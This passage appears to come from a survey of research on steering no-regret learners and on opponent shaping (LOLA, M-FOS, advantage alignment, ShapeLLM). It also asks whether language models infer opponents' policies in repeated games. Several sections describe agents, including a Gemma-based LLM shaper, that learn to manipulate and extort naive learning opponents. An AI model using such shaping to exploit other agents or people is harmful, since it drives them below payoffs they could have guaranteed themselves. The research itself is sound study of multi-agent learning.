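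Against some mean-based learners, the agent needs exponentially many rounds to find its Stackelberg mix. Brown and colleagues construct games in which the learner has safe actions that do fairly well against several of the agent's actions. A mean-based learner keeps choosing a safe action until one of the agent's actions dominates the record of past play, so the agent must test for a very long time before it sees the best response it is looking for. A learner with low swap regret cannot keep playing a safe action that is no longer a best response, so the agent can find its Stackelberg mix in polynomial time. Low swap regret therefore protects a learner from manipulation but also makes the learner easier to lead to the Stackelberg outcome.

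*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that no method works against all no-regret learners, even if the agent knows that the learner's payoff table is one of only two. For example, suppose that in the first game the learner might instead earn 3 by replying to the agent's D with Right. With that payoff, the learner would choose Right whenever p is below 3/4, and the agent's Stackelberg value would be 3.75.

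To tell the two tables apart, the agent has to test values of p between 1/2 and 3/4. With the original table, such tests can reduce its payoff by at least 1.5 a round, so it must limit them to a vanishing share of rounds. But a learner with the other table can then answer every test with Left, as if it had the original one, and still have low regret at the end. The agent settles for 3.5 and loses 0.25 a round for the rest of the match. Brown and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the learner's regret to be low throughout the match, which prevents the learner from answering a long early test wrongly.

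Zhang and colleagues show that the agent can succeed if it knows more about how the learner updates its policy. They consider two cases, in both of which the agent can see the learner's action probabilities:

- The learner has two actions and always shifts towards the one that would have done better in the last round. The direction of each shift shows which side of the switching point the agent's mix was on, so ten tests can locate it to within about a thousandth.
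- The learner uses mirror ascent, a family of gradient methods that includes multiplicative weights, and the agent knows its exact update rule and step sizes. The agent plays each of its actions repeatedly and works backwards from the changes in the learner's probabilities to the payoffs that caused them. Averaging removes any random noise in the updates.

In both cases, the agent spends a small share of the match learning, then commits to a mixed strategy with a safety margin. If the learner's regret over T rounds is f(T), the agent's commitment earns it about √(T f(T)) less in total than receiving its Stackelberg value every round. Zhang and colleagues prove that this rate is essentially the best possible, even when the agent knows the payoffs.

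### Which algorithm should the learner use?

If both players use algorithms with low swap regret, at least one of them can often gain by switching to a fixed commitment. Brown and colleagues prove that such a gain is possible in almost all games without a pure-strategy equilibrium, though zero-sum games are an important exception. A player can also gain in some games that have a pure-strategy equilibrium, such as the first game, where the agent would raise its average from 2 to nearly 3.5.

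The learner in that game earns 1 in equilibrium but little more than 0.5 once the agent commits. It could do better by announcing that it will play Right as long as the agent always plays D, and will otherwise play Left for ever. The agent would earn 3 by complying and at most about 2 by refusing, so it would comply, and the learner would earn 1 a round. A learner that carried out this threat would not be a no-regret learner, because it would keep playing Left even if Right became better.

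The threat works only if the learner is right about what the agent wants. If the agent cares only about the outcome in which it plays D and the learner plays Left, the agent would play U once to trigger the threat and then play D forever, leaving the learner with nothing. A no-regret learner would have averaged at least about 0.5.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, study this choice for a learner that doesn't know the agent's payoffs. The learner commits to an algorithm, and the agent responds with whatever sequence of play earns it the most. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other does at least as well in the long run against every possible agent and substantially better against at least one. In some games, multiplicative weights is not Pareto-optimal. Every algorithm with low swap regret is, but so are infinitely many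 others. In some settings, both players gain if the learner uses an algorithm that the agent can manipulate.

Their proofs describe each algorithm by its menu, the set of long-run frequencies of action pairs that an agent can produce by playing against it. All algorithms with low swap regret have the same menu, and the menu of every other no-regret algorithm contains it. An agent that knows the game can therefore get 3.5 against any no-regret learner in the first game, and a learner must risk high regret to prevent this.

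If the learner has a list of payoffs the agent might have, with a probability for each, it can design an algorithm for that list. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) shows how to find the best no-regret algorithm in polynomial time. This algorithm offers each type of agent a particular pattern of play and switches to a low-swap-regret algorithm if the agent departs from it. The learner may earn more without the no-regret requirement, as with the threat, but the paper's method for that case is efficient only if the game or the list is small. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm, with no such limit, for a learner that wants only to maximise its payoff against the worst agent on the list.

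## Can an agent influence what its opponent learns?

An agent can learn through its own training how to influence what its opponent learns. In opponent shaping, the agent adjusts its policy by reinforcement learning and takes into account how its behaviour will change the opponent's policy. The plans for exploiting no-regret learners, by contrast, had to be worked out from the learner's rule. Researchers usually compare a shaping agent with a naive learner, which treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. Two naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting in every round.

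### LOLA: looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA, which maximises the payoff the agent will get after the opponent's next update. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two players' policies, V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) their expected payoffs, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ the gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. A naive agent follows ∇₁V₁. LOLA assumes that the opponent is about to take a naive step of its own:

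Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

where η is the opponent's step size. If this step is small, the agent's payoff afterwards is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The agent's own policy affects Δθ₂, so differentiating with respect to θ₁ produces an extra term:

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁

The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the agent's policy would change the opponent's learning, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent gains when the opponent's policy moves in each direction. Full differentiation gives one more term, because ∇₂V₁ also depends on θ₁. Foerster and colleagues left this term out, but *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) keeps it.

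A two-parameter version of the prisoner's dilemma shows what the extra term does. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q in every round. The agent cooperates with probability p if the opponent cooperated in the round before, and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used so far, their long-run averages are

V₁ = 1 − pq + 3q and V₂ = 1 − q + 3pq

A naive agent considers only the direct effect of raising p, which reduces its payoff at a rate of q. It therefore lowers p to zero, and the opponent learns to defect. LOLA adds η × 3 × (3 − p) to the agent's gradient, where 3 is the effect of p on the opponent's incentive to cooperate and 3 − p is the agent's gain from the opponent's cooperation. If p and q are both 0.5 and η is 0.1, the naive gradient is −0.5 and the extra term is +0.75, so a LOLA agent raises p. The opponent then raises q as long as p is above 1/3.

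This doesn't make the agent fair. Both players' updates are zero when p is 1/3 and q is 0.8. At that point the agent earns 3.13 a round, more than under mutual cooperation, and the opponent earns 1, the same as under mutual defection.

### What LOLA has to know, and what happens when both sides use it

To compute the extra term, the agent needs the opponent's payoffs, current parameters and learning step size, and the opponent must in fact learn by following its gradient. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the opponent's parameters from its actions. In the Coin Game, two players on a small grid earn one point for each coin they pick up, but when a player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses two points. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters chose their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. With estimated parameters, this fell to about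 60 per cent, while naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

Estimating an opponent's parameters is a doubtful approach because different parameters can produce the same behaviour. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* points out that LOLA can therefore make different updates against opponents that behave identically. It also reports that LOLA often fails to learn reciprocity when the policies are neural networks.

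Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma is milder than the one above. On a scale where mutual defection gives each player 0 and mutual cooperation gives each 1, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Several later studies use the same game with a constant added to every payoff, so all the results below are on this scale. Each policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each outcome of the previous round. Over 50 runs, pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged 0.94 a round, while pairs of naive learners averaged 0.02.

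When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, study the consequences in several games. In one, each player picks a number, and its loss is the square of the two numbers' sum minus twice its own number. Naive learners stop when the sum reaches 1. A LOLA agent raises its number further because it expects a naive opponent to respond by lowering theirs. With an assumed step size of 0.1, two LOLA agents stop only when the sum reaches 1.31, and their combined loss rises from 0 to 0.82.

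An agent could instead assume that its opponent uses LOLA, or that the opponent assumes this of the agent, and so on. If the updates converge as the levels increase, the two agents' assumptions become consistent. But in this game with a step size of 1, the updates roughly double with each level. Willi and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to produce a pair of updates in which each agent's assumption about the other is correct. They proved that even consistent updates can move the players away from a stable outcome such as a sum of 1, so false assumptions about the opponent are not the only reason that LOLA agents push too far.

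### Treating the opponent's learning as a longer game

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M-FOS, a method that avoids assumptions about how the opponent learns. It treats the opponent's whole learning process as one long game in which each step is an episode of the original game. After each episode, the opponent updates its policy by whatever rule it uses, and the agent chooses its next policy. The agent maximises its total payoff over, for example, 100 episodes. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem because the opponent's learning rule is part of the environment, just as a fixed opponent's policy was in the MDP. In small games, however, the agent could see the opponent's current policy.

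Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma results were:

| Players | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, naive | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA, naive | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| LOLA, LOLA | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| M-FOS, naive | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| M-FOS, LOLA | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| M-FOS, M-FOS | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the opponent is cooperative enough. It then alternates between defecting and a policy that still gives the opponent some reason to cooperate. The naive learner adjusts in steps too small to keep up with these switches, so it earns less than zero, the payoff it could have guaranteed by always defecting.

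M-FOS still earned 1.29 against an opponent that avoids this delay by seeing the agent's next policy and playing a best response to it. The policy M-FOS found resembles the extortion policies that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. These link the two players' payoffs so that whenever the opponent raises its own payoff by cooperating more, the extortioner's payoff rises by more.

Foerster and colleagues had found no benefit in trying to exploit LOLA with a version that looks one level further ahead, which earned 0.83 against LOLA, less than the 0.96 that LOLA earned against itself. M-FOS did much better when trained with a genetic algorithm, which produced the policy that exploits LOLA. Training it with a policy-gradient method ended close to mutual cooperation, with 0.97 for M-FOS and 0.98 for LOLA. Lu and colleagues tried both methods and reported the better result for each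 pairing.

The outcome for two shapers also depends on the game. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both go straight, each loses 100. In Lu and colleagues' tests, two LOLA agents averaged −86 because both kept going straight to make the other swerve. In Willi and colleagues' tests, LOLA agents using the first-order expansion also crashed. Agents using the exact payoff after the opponent's step swerved when they assumed large steps.

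M-FOS uses one policy to play the game and another to direct it from episode to episode. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies this design in a method called Shaper, which uses a single recurrent network. The network's memory carries over from one episode to the next, so its actions can respond during play to how the opponent is changing.

### Changing how the agent credits its actions

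Two newer methods shape the opponent by changing how much credit a policy-gradient update gives each action. Both use first derivatives, which are easier to estimate from play than LOLA's second derivatives.

The first, advantage alignment, relies on the advantage of an action, meaning how much more a player can expect to earn after that action than on average in the same state. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, give the modified advantage for agent i as

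A*ᵢ(t) = Aᵢ(t) + βγ Σⱼ [ Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aᵢ(k) ] Aⱼ(t)

Here Aᵢ(t) is the ordinary advantage of the players' actions in round t, j runs over the other players, k runs over the rounds before t, and β sets the strength of the shaping. If play has gone better for the agent than expected, the sum in brackets is positive and the formula favours actions that benefit the other players. If play has gone worse, it favours actions that harm them.

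For example, suppose both players in the original prisoner's dilemma currently cooperate half the time and ignore the past. Cooperating then has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1.5 for the opponent. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, a past sum of +2 gives cooperation a modified advantage of −0.5 + 0.9 × 2 × 1.5 = 2.2. A past sum of −2 makes it −3.2. The agent therefore learns to reciprocate, but it needs some knowledge of the opponent's payoffs to estimate the opponent's advantage.

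Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, address a different problem. Learners usually update their policies after a batch of B games played in parallel. If B is 100, one action in one game has only a small effect on the opponent's update, but that update then affects all 100 games. An agent that credits the action only with later rewards from the same game will underestimate this effect a hundredfold. Their method multiplies ∇ log π for each action by

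(1/B) × (remaining rewards in this episode of this game) + (1/B) × (rewards in all later episodes of all B games)

and adds up the results over the whole batch. The agent doesn't need the opponent's parameters, payoffs or learning rule, because its network reads the history of many episodes and can infer from it how the opponent is learning. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network with the M-FOS update, which gives too much weight to the current episode, the agents ended up defecting.

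### Why shaping can lead to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues propose a three-step explanation for why these agents cooperate even though none of them receives a reward for being fair. They base it on experiments with exact gradients and policies that remember one round.

1. **A shaper learns to extort a naive learner.** It makes cooperation worthwhile for the learner but keeps most of the gain. Even a shaper that starts out always defecting discovers this.
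2. **Two extortioners push each other towards cooperation.** Suppose each cooperates with probability 0.5 after the other has cooperated and otherwise defects. In the original prisoner's dilemma, one extra act of cooperation then costs a player 1 and brings back an expected 1.5 in the next round, so both players learn to cooperate more.
3. **A mixed population keeps both pressures going.** Games against naive learners pull the agents away from permanent defection, and games against other shapers pull them away from extortion.

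Groups made up only of shapers could not escape mutual defection. Each shaper updates its policy only after many episodes, so none of them sees another learn during the period it is trying to influence. They therefore never experience defection making the other player less cooperative later.

The same account explains why two LOLA agents cooperate when they look only a few learning steps ahead but earn little when they look 20 steps ahead. LOLA simulates its opponent as a naive learner that starts from the opponent's real policy. After a few simulated steps, that learner still resembles the real opponent, which is itself an extortioner. After 20 steps, it has become an ordinary naive learner, so each agent learns only to extort. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this by training a new naive learner against the resulting policy, which extorted it.

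### Cooperation without separate shapers and learners

In February 2026, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues asked in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* whether one kind of agent could fill both roles. A network that uses the history of play to adapt to its opponent, as AlphaExploitem does in poker, already behaves like a learner within a single match. Other agents might therefore learn to extort it through slower weight updates during training.

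They used a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its training games against another learning agent and half against an opponent with a one-round memory, whose five cooperation probabilities were drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced. Weis and colleagues tried two training methods:

- Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard policy-gradient method.
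- Predictive policy improvement trains a network to predict the actions, observations and rewards in recorded games. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice towards the action that does better.

Over 10 runs, agents trained by either method came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then made two changes separately, and each led to mutual defection. First, they told the agents at the start of each game whether they faced another learning agent and, if not, the opponent's exact probabilities. The agents no longer had to work out how to respond from the history, so other agents could not influence them through the history. Second, they removed the random opponents, which left the agents little reason to learn to adapt within a game.

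The second change was larger for the predictive agents, because Weis and colleagues also replaced the agents' pretraining games with random moves. But the A2C agents had no such pretraining and ended up defecting too, so the varied opponents seem to matter.

Weis and colleagues also tested each step of the proposed mechanism:

1. They trained an agent only against the random opponents. It learned to identify an opponent and approach the best response within a single game.
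2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. Predictive agents earned about 0.9 a round this way and A2C agents about 1.25, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation.
3. They trained two extortioners against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within games and then across training.

The third step was less reliable for A2C. Over five runs, the agents first moved towards cooperation, but some later went back to defecting. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. They also suspected from the A2C extortioner's irregular play in the second step that it had found a complicated weakness in its particular opponent. The evidence for the full sequence is therefore stronger for the predictive agents.

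### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested shaping with two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight language model. Their method, ShapeLLM, follows the approach of M-FOS and Shaper. In each round, both models receive a description of the game and the last pair of actions, then answer with a single token. The opponent updates its weights after every 20-round episode. The shaper updates only after five episodes, and its prompt also includes how many times each outcome has occurred across those episodes.

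The table shows average payoffs per round after training. The prisoner's dilemma has the original payoffs, with 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
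| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, then much less, and kept to that lower rate while the opponent continued to cooperate. Near the end of training, the shaper defected almost all the time. It did equally well against opponents that began by cooperating 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. A naive learner that also received counts of the outcomes in the current episode gained no advantage in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies, so these counts alone do not explain the shaper's success.

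These results show how badly a learner can be misled, but they depend on the learner being weak. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent earned 0.10, although always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1. In matching pennies, it lost almost every round, although tossing a coin would have given it an average score of zero. Garcia Segura and colleagues lowered the naive learners' learning rate to keep training stable, and the training also penalised the learners for moving far from the original model. Both measures may have slowed the learners' recovery. Since the scores come from games played after training, they don't show whether the opponent would eventually have corrected its mistake.

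The last two games show that a shaper can lead a naive learner to an outcome that is good for both when that outcome gives the shaper its highest reward. In Stag Hunt, both players do best by hunting stag together, and in the last game, the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation was raised from 3 to 6, making it the shaper's best outcome. These games therefore do not test whether self-interest leads a shaper to cooperate in a dilemma. Every experiment paired one shaper with one naive learner, so none shows how two shaping language models would play against each other.

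### A route to cooperation or a means of extortion?

Whether a shaping agent exploits its opponent or cooperates with it depends mainly on whether the opponent also shapes. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) reports that M-FOS commonly exploits naive learners when it trains against them and learns reciprocity when it trains against another M-FOS agent. Meulemans and colleagues found that agents trained in a mixed population cooperated with each other but extorted naive learners, telling the two apart from the history alone.

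Extortion can leave a naive learner better off than it would have been without a shaper. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a naive learner earned 0.48 against LOLA and only 0.02 against another naive learner. But M-FOS and ShapeLLM left their opponents with less than they could have guaranteed themselves by always defecting. A no-regret learner would avoid such losses in the prisoner's dilemma, but it would also give up the gains from cooperation.

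The case for shaping as a route to cooperation is weaker, because whether agents cooperate depends on how they are trained. Lu and colleagues had to train M-FOS against naive learners at first and gradually replace them with other M-FOS agents. Weis and colleagues' agents defected unless they trained against varied opponents, and Meulemans and colleagues' agents defected unless their training included naive opponents. Developers who train their agents separately might not provide the right mixture of opponents. Even if they did, agents from different developers might not cooperate with each other, since the cooperating agents in these experiments had usually learned by the same method.

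Some of these results carry over to slightly larger games. In the Coin Game, M-FOS earned 44 points while its naive-learner opponent earned −25. Two M-FOS agents playing each other earned about 21 each, compared with 4 each for two naive learners. Meulemans and colleagues used a game in which two players collect apples, can temporarily freeze each other, and can clean a nearby river to make the apples grow faster. Their agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning. When their agents played each other, they shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by other methods.

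The largest test, by Duque and colleagues, simulates five companies and three investors over a century of climate risk. Agents trained with advantage alignment produced more total wealth than the comparison agents. But the simulation's original settings created almost no conflict between private and common interests, so Duque and colleagues made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective to create one.

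All of these games have rewards that the researchers chose and a clear way to cooperate. Shapers can also need far more experience than they would get outside a simulation. M-FOS and the agents of Meulemans and colleagues trained against opponents whose learning was repeatedly restarted, so they could try many ways of influencing the same learning process. An agent that meets a real opponent once cannot restart that opponent's learning, so it would have to rely on what it had learned from simulated opponents. These experiments give little evidence of how well that works when the real opponent learns differently from the simulated ones.

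## Do language models infer their opponents' policies?

A language model can adapt to an opponent without any change to its weights, because its prompt can contain the whole record of play. But a high score doesn't prove that the model has worked out the opponent's policy. Scoring well, predicting the opponent's next action and tracking what the opponent believes are separate abilities. In matching pennies, for example, an agent can beat a player who favours heads by repeating whatever has won most often, without predicting anything. Kang's theorem about "reasonably reasoning" agents assumes that they can predict their opponents' actions, while the shaping experiments with Gemma 2 2B measured only the models' scores.

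### GPT-4 could predict a partner but did not use the prediction

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models in ten-round games. In their version of battle of the sexes, a player earns 10 if both players choose its favourite option, 7 if both choose the other option and 0 if their choices differ. One partner alternated between the options. Matching its choices would have earned GPT-4 an average of 8.5 a round, but GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time and averaged 5.

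GPT-4 recognised the pattern in its partner's moves. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's next move, it answered correctly from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 if they presented the game as one between two other players. When they told GPT-4 to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate from round 5, and the two players' choices matched in 80 per cent of rounds instead of 50. The same prompt also improved coordination when 195 people played against GPT-4. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt slightly increased mutual cooperation but made no detectable difference to people's scores.

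GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected in round one and cooperated from then on. Defecting was the best response, because that partner would have cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 earned 90 of a possible 95 points. Its play doesn't show whether it had identified the partner's policy, because it would have played the same way if it had been following grim trigger.

Tests of later models give mixed results. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the end of repeated battle-of-the-sexes games, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Language models played both sides, so similar habits could explain the coordination as well as opponent modelling could. *Position* (2024) separately scores how well models such as Mistral Large 2 predict a partner and how well they respond to it.

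*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) had people and frontier language models, including Gemini models, play repeated rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots. It used AlphaEvolve, a program-search system, to find programs that reproduce each player's choices. The programs for the language models contained more sophisticated opponent models than the programs for people. These programs usefully describe how the language models behave, but a different internal process could produce the same choices.

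### Hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, October 2026) measures the three abilities separately. It uses a hide-and-seek game equivalent to matching pennies, in which the seeker wants the two choices to match and the hider wants them to differ. Each test consisted of 20 matches of 50 rounds.

The most important opponents were simulated players at different levels of reasoning, starting with a level-0 player that only estimates how often the language model chooses each action. Since these opponents are programs, the researchers knew exactly what each opponent believed about the language model and how likely that opponent was to choose each action.

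Larger models did not reliably score higher. Against a level-2 opponent, Qwen2.5-3B averaged −4.9 points a match as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while Qwen2.5-72B averaged −13.0 and −16.1. Tossing a coin would have averaged zero, so the opponent was exploiting regularities in both models' play. More reasoning did not reliably help either. As hider, GPT-OSS-20B averaged −1.6, −3.0 and −2.3 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. These comparisons combine runs with somewhat different settings, so they do not isolate the effect of size or effort.

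Simple opponents were far easier. With reasoning turned on, Gemma 4 31B averaged +43.9 as hider against a player that repeats a winning move and changes a losing one, but −1.8 against the level-2 player.

Xie and colleagues also tried a prompt that asks the model to identify the opponent's strategy, predict its next action and work out the best reply before choosing. Against the level-2 opponent, this raised GPT-5.4's payoff as hider by 9.0 points a match, but its gain of 1.7 as seeker could have been due to chance. Qwen2.5-32B did much worse with this prompt against the player that repeats winning moves, losing 27 points a match as seeker and 32 as hider. The benefit that Akata and colleagues found for GPT-4 therefore doesn't extend to every model.

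Such a prompt can fail when the model names a best reply that does not fit its own prediction. As seeker, Qwen2.5-7B named a reply that fitted its prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions, though it always played the reply it named. In a smaller test on recorded matches, all of GPT-5.4's choices fitted its forecasts.

### Why the constant guess matters

Xie and colleagues scored forecasts by the mean squared difference between the forecast and the opponent's true action probability. They compared each model with a constant guess of 0.5, because a forecast can have a small error simply because the true probability is close to 0.5. If the true probability is always either 0.3 or 0.7, the constant guess has an error of 0.04, although it contains no information about the opponent.

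A forecaster can have a larger error than the constant guess and still choose the best action every time. In the same example, forecasts of 0.05 and 0.95 have an error of 0.0625, even though each is on the correct side of one half.

| Model and task | Error | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, forecasting actions | 0.168 | 0.052 |
| The same model after fine-tuning on good replies | 0.131 | 0.052 |
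| Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on action probabilities, with a description of the opponent | 0.010 | 0.059 |
| GPT-5.4, reporting the opponent's belief from the history | 0.027 | 0.013 |

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on good replies improved its play against the level-2 opponent in both roles. In one version, its payoff as seeker rose from −13.5 to +2.3. But a fine-tuned version still forecast much less accurately than the constant guess (second row). Overconfidence doesn't fully explain this, because within matches its forecasts tended to fall when the true probability rose.

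The version in the third row learned directly from the simulator's probabilities. The description gave the opponent's type, its parameters, and the format and starting values of its internal state, but not its current beliefs or the rule for updating them. In a new set of matches, withholding the description raised the error from about 0.012 to 0.052, close to the earlier error of a constant guess. The model had learned to forecast an opponent whose type it knew, but its forecasts were much less accurate when it also had to infer the type.

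Removing the description from half the training examples reduced the model's forecast error when no description was given from 0.049 to 0.034. Forecasts improved for level-1 and level-2 opponents but worsened for level-0 opponents. These forecasts all came from recorded ten-round matches, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have earned more in live play.

Ten rounds contained more information about the opponent than GPT-5.4 extracted. From the same observations, a predictor trained on similar opponents had an error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4, which had no such training.

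GPT-5.4 did much better when it didn't have to infer the opponent's belief. In 54 decisions from six recorded matches, it chose the best action 66.7 per cent of the time using its own estimate of that belief and 96.3 per cent of the time when given the correct one. It chose worse with beliefs from other matches than with the correct ones, so it was using the content of the beliefs. However, the correct belief nearly reveals the best action, because a hider that expects the seeker to go left will probably go right. The experiment shows that GPT-5.4 could choose an action once it had the correct belief, but the bottom row of the table shows that its own belief reports were less accurate than a constant guess.

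### Building an explicit model of the opponent

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SOM*, ask the language model to build its opponent model as a graph, separately from making a prediction. The graph begins with arrows from everything the agent can observe to the opponent's action. The method then repeats these steps:

1. After the opponent acts, the language model writes an explanation of what might have led to the action.
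2. A second prompt extracts intermediate steps from the explanation, such as a belief the opponent may have held, and adds them to the graph.
3. The method counts how often each step recurs and keeps only the most frequent ones.
4. To predict the next action, the language model works through the graph one step at a time, guided by examples from earlier correct predictions.

In one test, GPT-4o agents chose numbers from 1 to 100, and the player closest to 80 per cent of the average won. Agents using the method won 53 per cent of games on average, compared with 45 per cent for those using a prompt based on levels of reasoning. They also survived longest in a bidding game, averaging 7.8 rounds compared with 7.1 for agents using that prompt.

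Better prediction explains only part of the improvement. Against one type of opponent, the graph with direct arrows reduced GPT-4o's prediction error from 43 to 30 per cent and raised its win rate from 4 to 19 per cent. Adding the intermediate steps reduced the error only slightly further, to 27 per cent, but raised the win rate to 51 per cent. Small improvements in prediction may matter a lot in a game where the closest number wins, or the steps may have helped GPT-4o choose its own number in some other way.

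The experiments also don't show that the inferred beliefs were true. The method keeps a chain of reasoning whenever the final prediction is right, but a false belief can lead to a correct prediction. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their "causal" arrows are dependencies inferred from observation, not verified causes. A test against opponents with known beliefs, like those in hide-and-seek, could check whether the inferred beliefs are accurate.

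Weaker models won more often when given a finished graph. Cao and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B the graph and examples that GPT-4o had built, and its win rate against the same opponent rose from 7 to 31 per cent. Mixtral-8B's rose from 2 to 27 per cent. Like GPT-5.4 with supplied beliefs, these models could use information about an opponent that they had not inferred themselves.

### Fictitious play with written plans

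Another approach prepares for adaptive opponents before the match. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assign each player a language-model agent that writes a plan in ordinary words. In every round, the method summarises each player's past plans as a mixture, and each agent writes a new plan that responds to the others' mixtures. After four rounds, a summary of each player's plans becomes its final policy. The agents never observe the opponent they will actually face, so they anticipate possible replies instead of inferring a particular policy.

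Shen and colleagues tested fictitious play with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in 13 games and negotiations. In a tournament, the resulting plans scored 0.533 on average, barely more than the 0.527 for a prompt telling the model to reason about the other players. The advantage was larger when another language model spent ten rounds rewriting its own plan to exploit each finished plan. In the worst of those rounds, plans from fictitious play averaged 0.421, compared with 0.369 for that prompt and 0.355 for plans written in one attempt.

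Averaging over past plans did not help in every game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a version that responded only to the latest plan scored 0.899 in the tournament, while the full method scored 0.500. Shen and colleagues explain that the simpler version quickly settled on always defecting, which did well against the other plans there but would do badly against tit-for-tat. The full method also had no clear advantage in games such as tic-tac-toe and Nim, where a player can work out good moves position by position.

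### Reading or rebuilding the opponent's program

Players who submit programs that can read each other can base their choices on the opponent's actual policy. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. For example, a program might cooperate only if the other program is identical to it. Two copies then cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. But a trivial difference in the code would prevent cooperation, so Lin and colleagues use a language model to interpret what the opponent's program does.

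In experiments that Lin and colleagues published in December 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the programs, but the finished programs did not read each other during play. The agents quickly found the best outcome in three coordination games, including one where the best outcome was worth 11 points and a mismatch could lose 30. In the foraging game, results varied widely and later declined, so Lin and colleagues kept the best version from an earlier step. The players' interests were aligned in all these games, so they had no reason to hide or misrepresent their programs. Lin and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with first using language models in this way.

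A model that cannot see its opponent's code can try to reconstruct it from play. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 75 hidden programs in five games, including poker and a snake game. Over five rounds, each model watched the hidden program play, wrote its own version and compared the two programs' actions. It could also write up to five test opponents a round to provoke informative behaviour. GPT-5 reduced the initial difference between the two programs' actions by 72 per cent, and GPT-oss-120b by 34 per cent.

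The rebuilt programs were useful even when inexact. In a separate test with five models and four of the games, access to rebuilt code helped every model win more often against the hidden program, though the real code helped more. Writing test opponents had a smaller effect on how well models rebuilt the code, helping DeepSeek v4 Pro most and GPT-5 slightly, but making almost no difference on average for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B. GPT-5 designed one test opponent to survive longer and so expose more of the target's behaviour, whereas GPT-5.4-mini often submitted ones that did nothing.

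More reasoning did help in this setting. With OpenAI's Codex coding tool, GPT-5.5's average difference from the hidden programs fell from 0.12 at low reasoning effort to 0.08 at high effort. One likely reason is that the model could run its candidate program against the records and correct it, which the models playing hide-and-seek could not do.

These results are the strongest evidence here that some language models can infer much of an opponent's policy from play. But the hidden programs did not learn between games, conceal their policies or react to being tested. Rahmani and colleagues expect opponents that do these things to be substantially harder to reconstruct.
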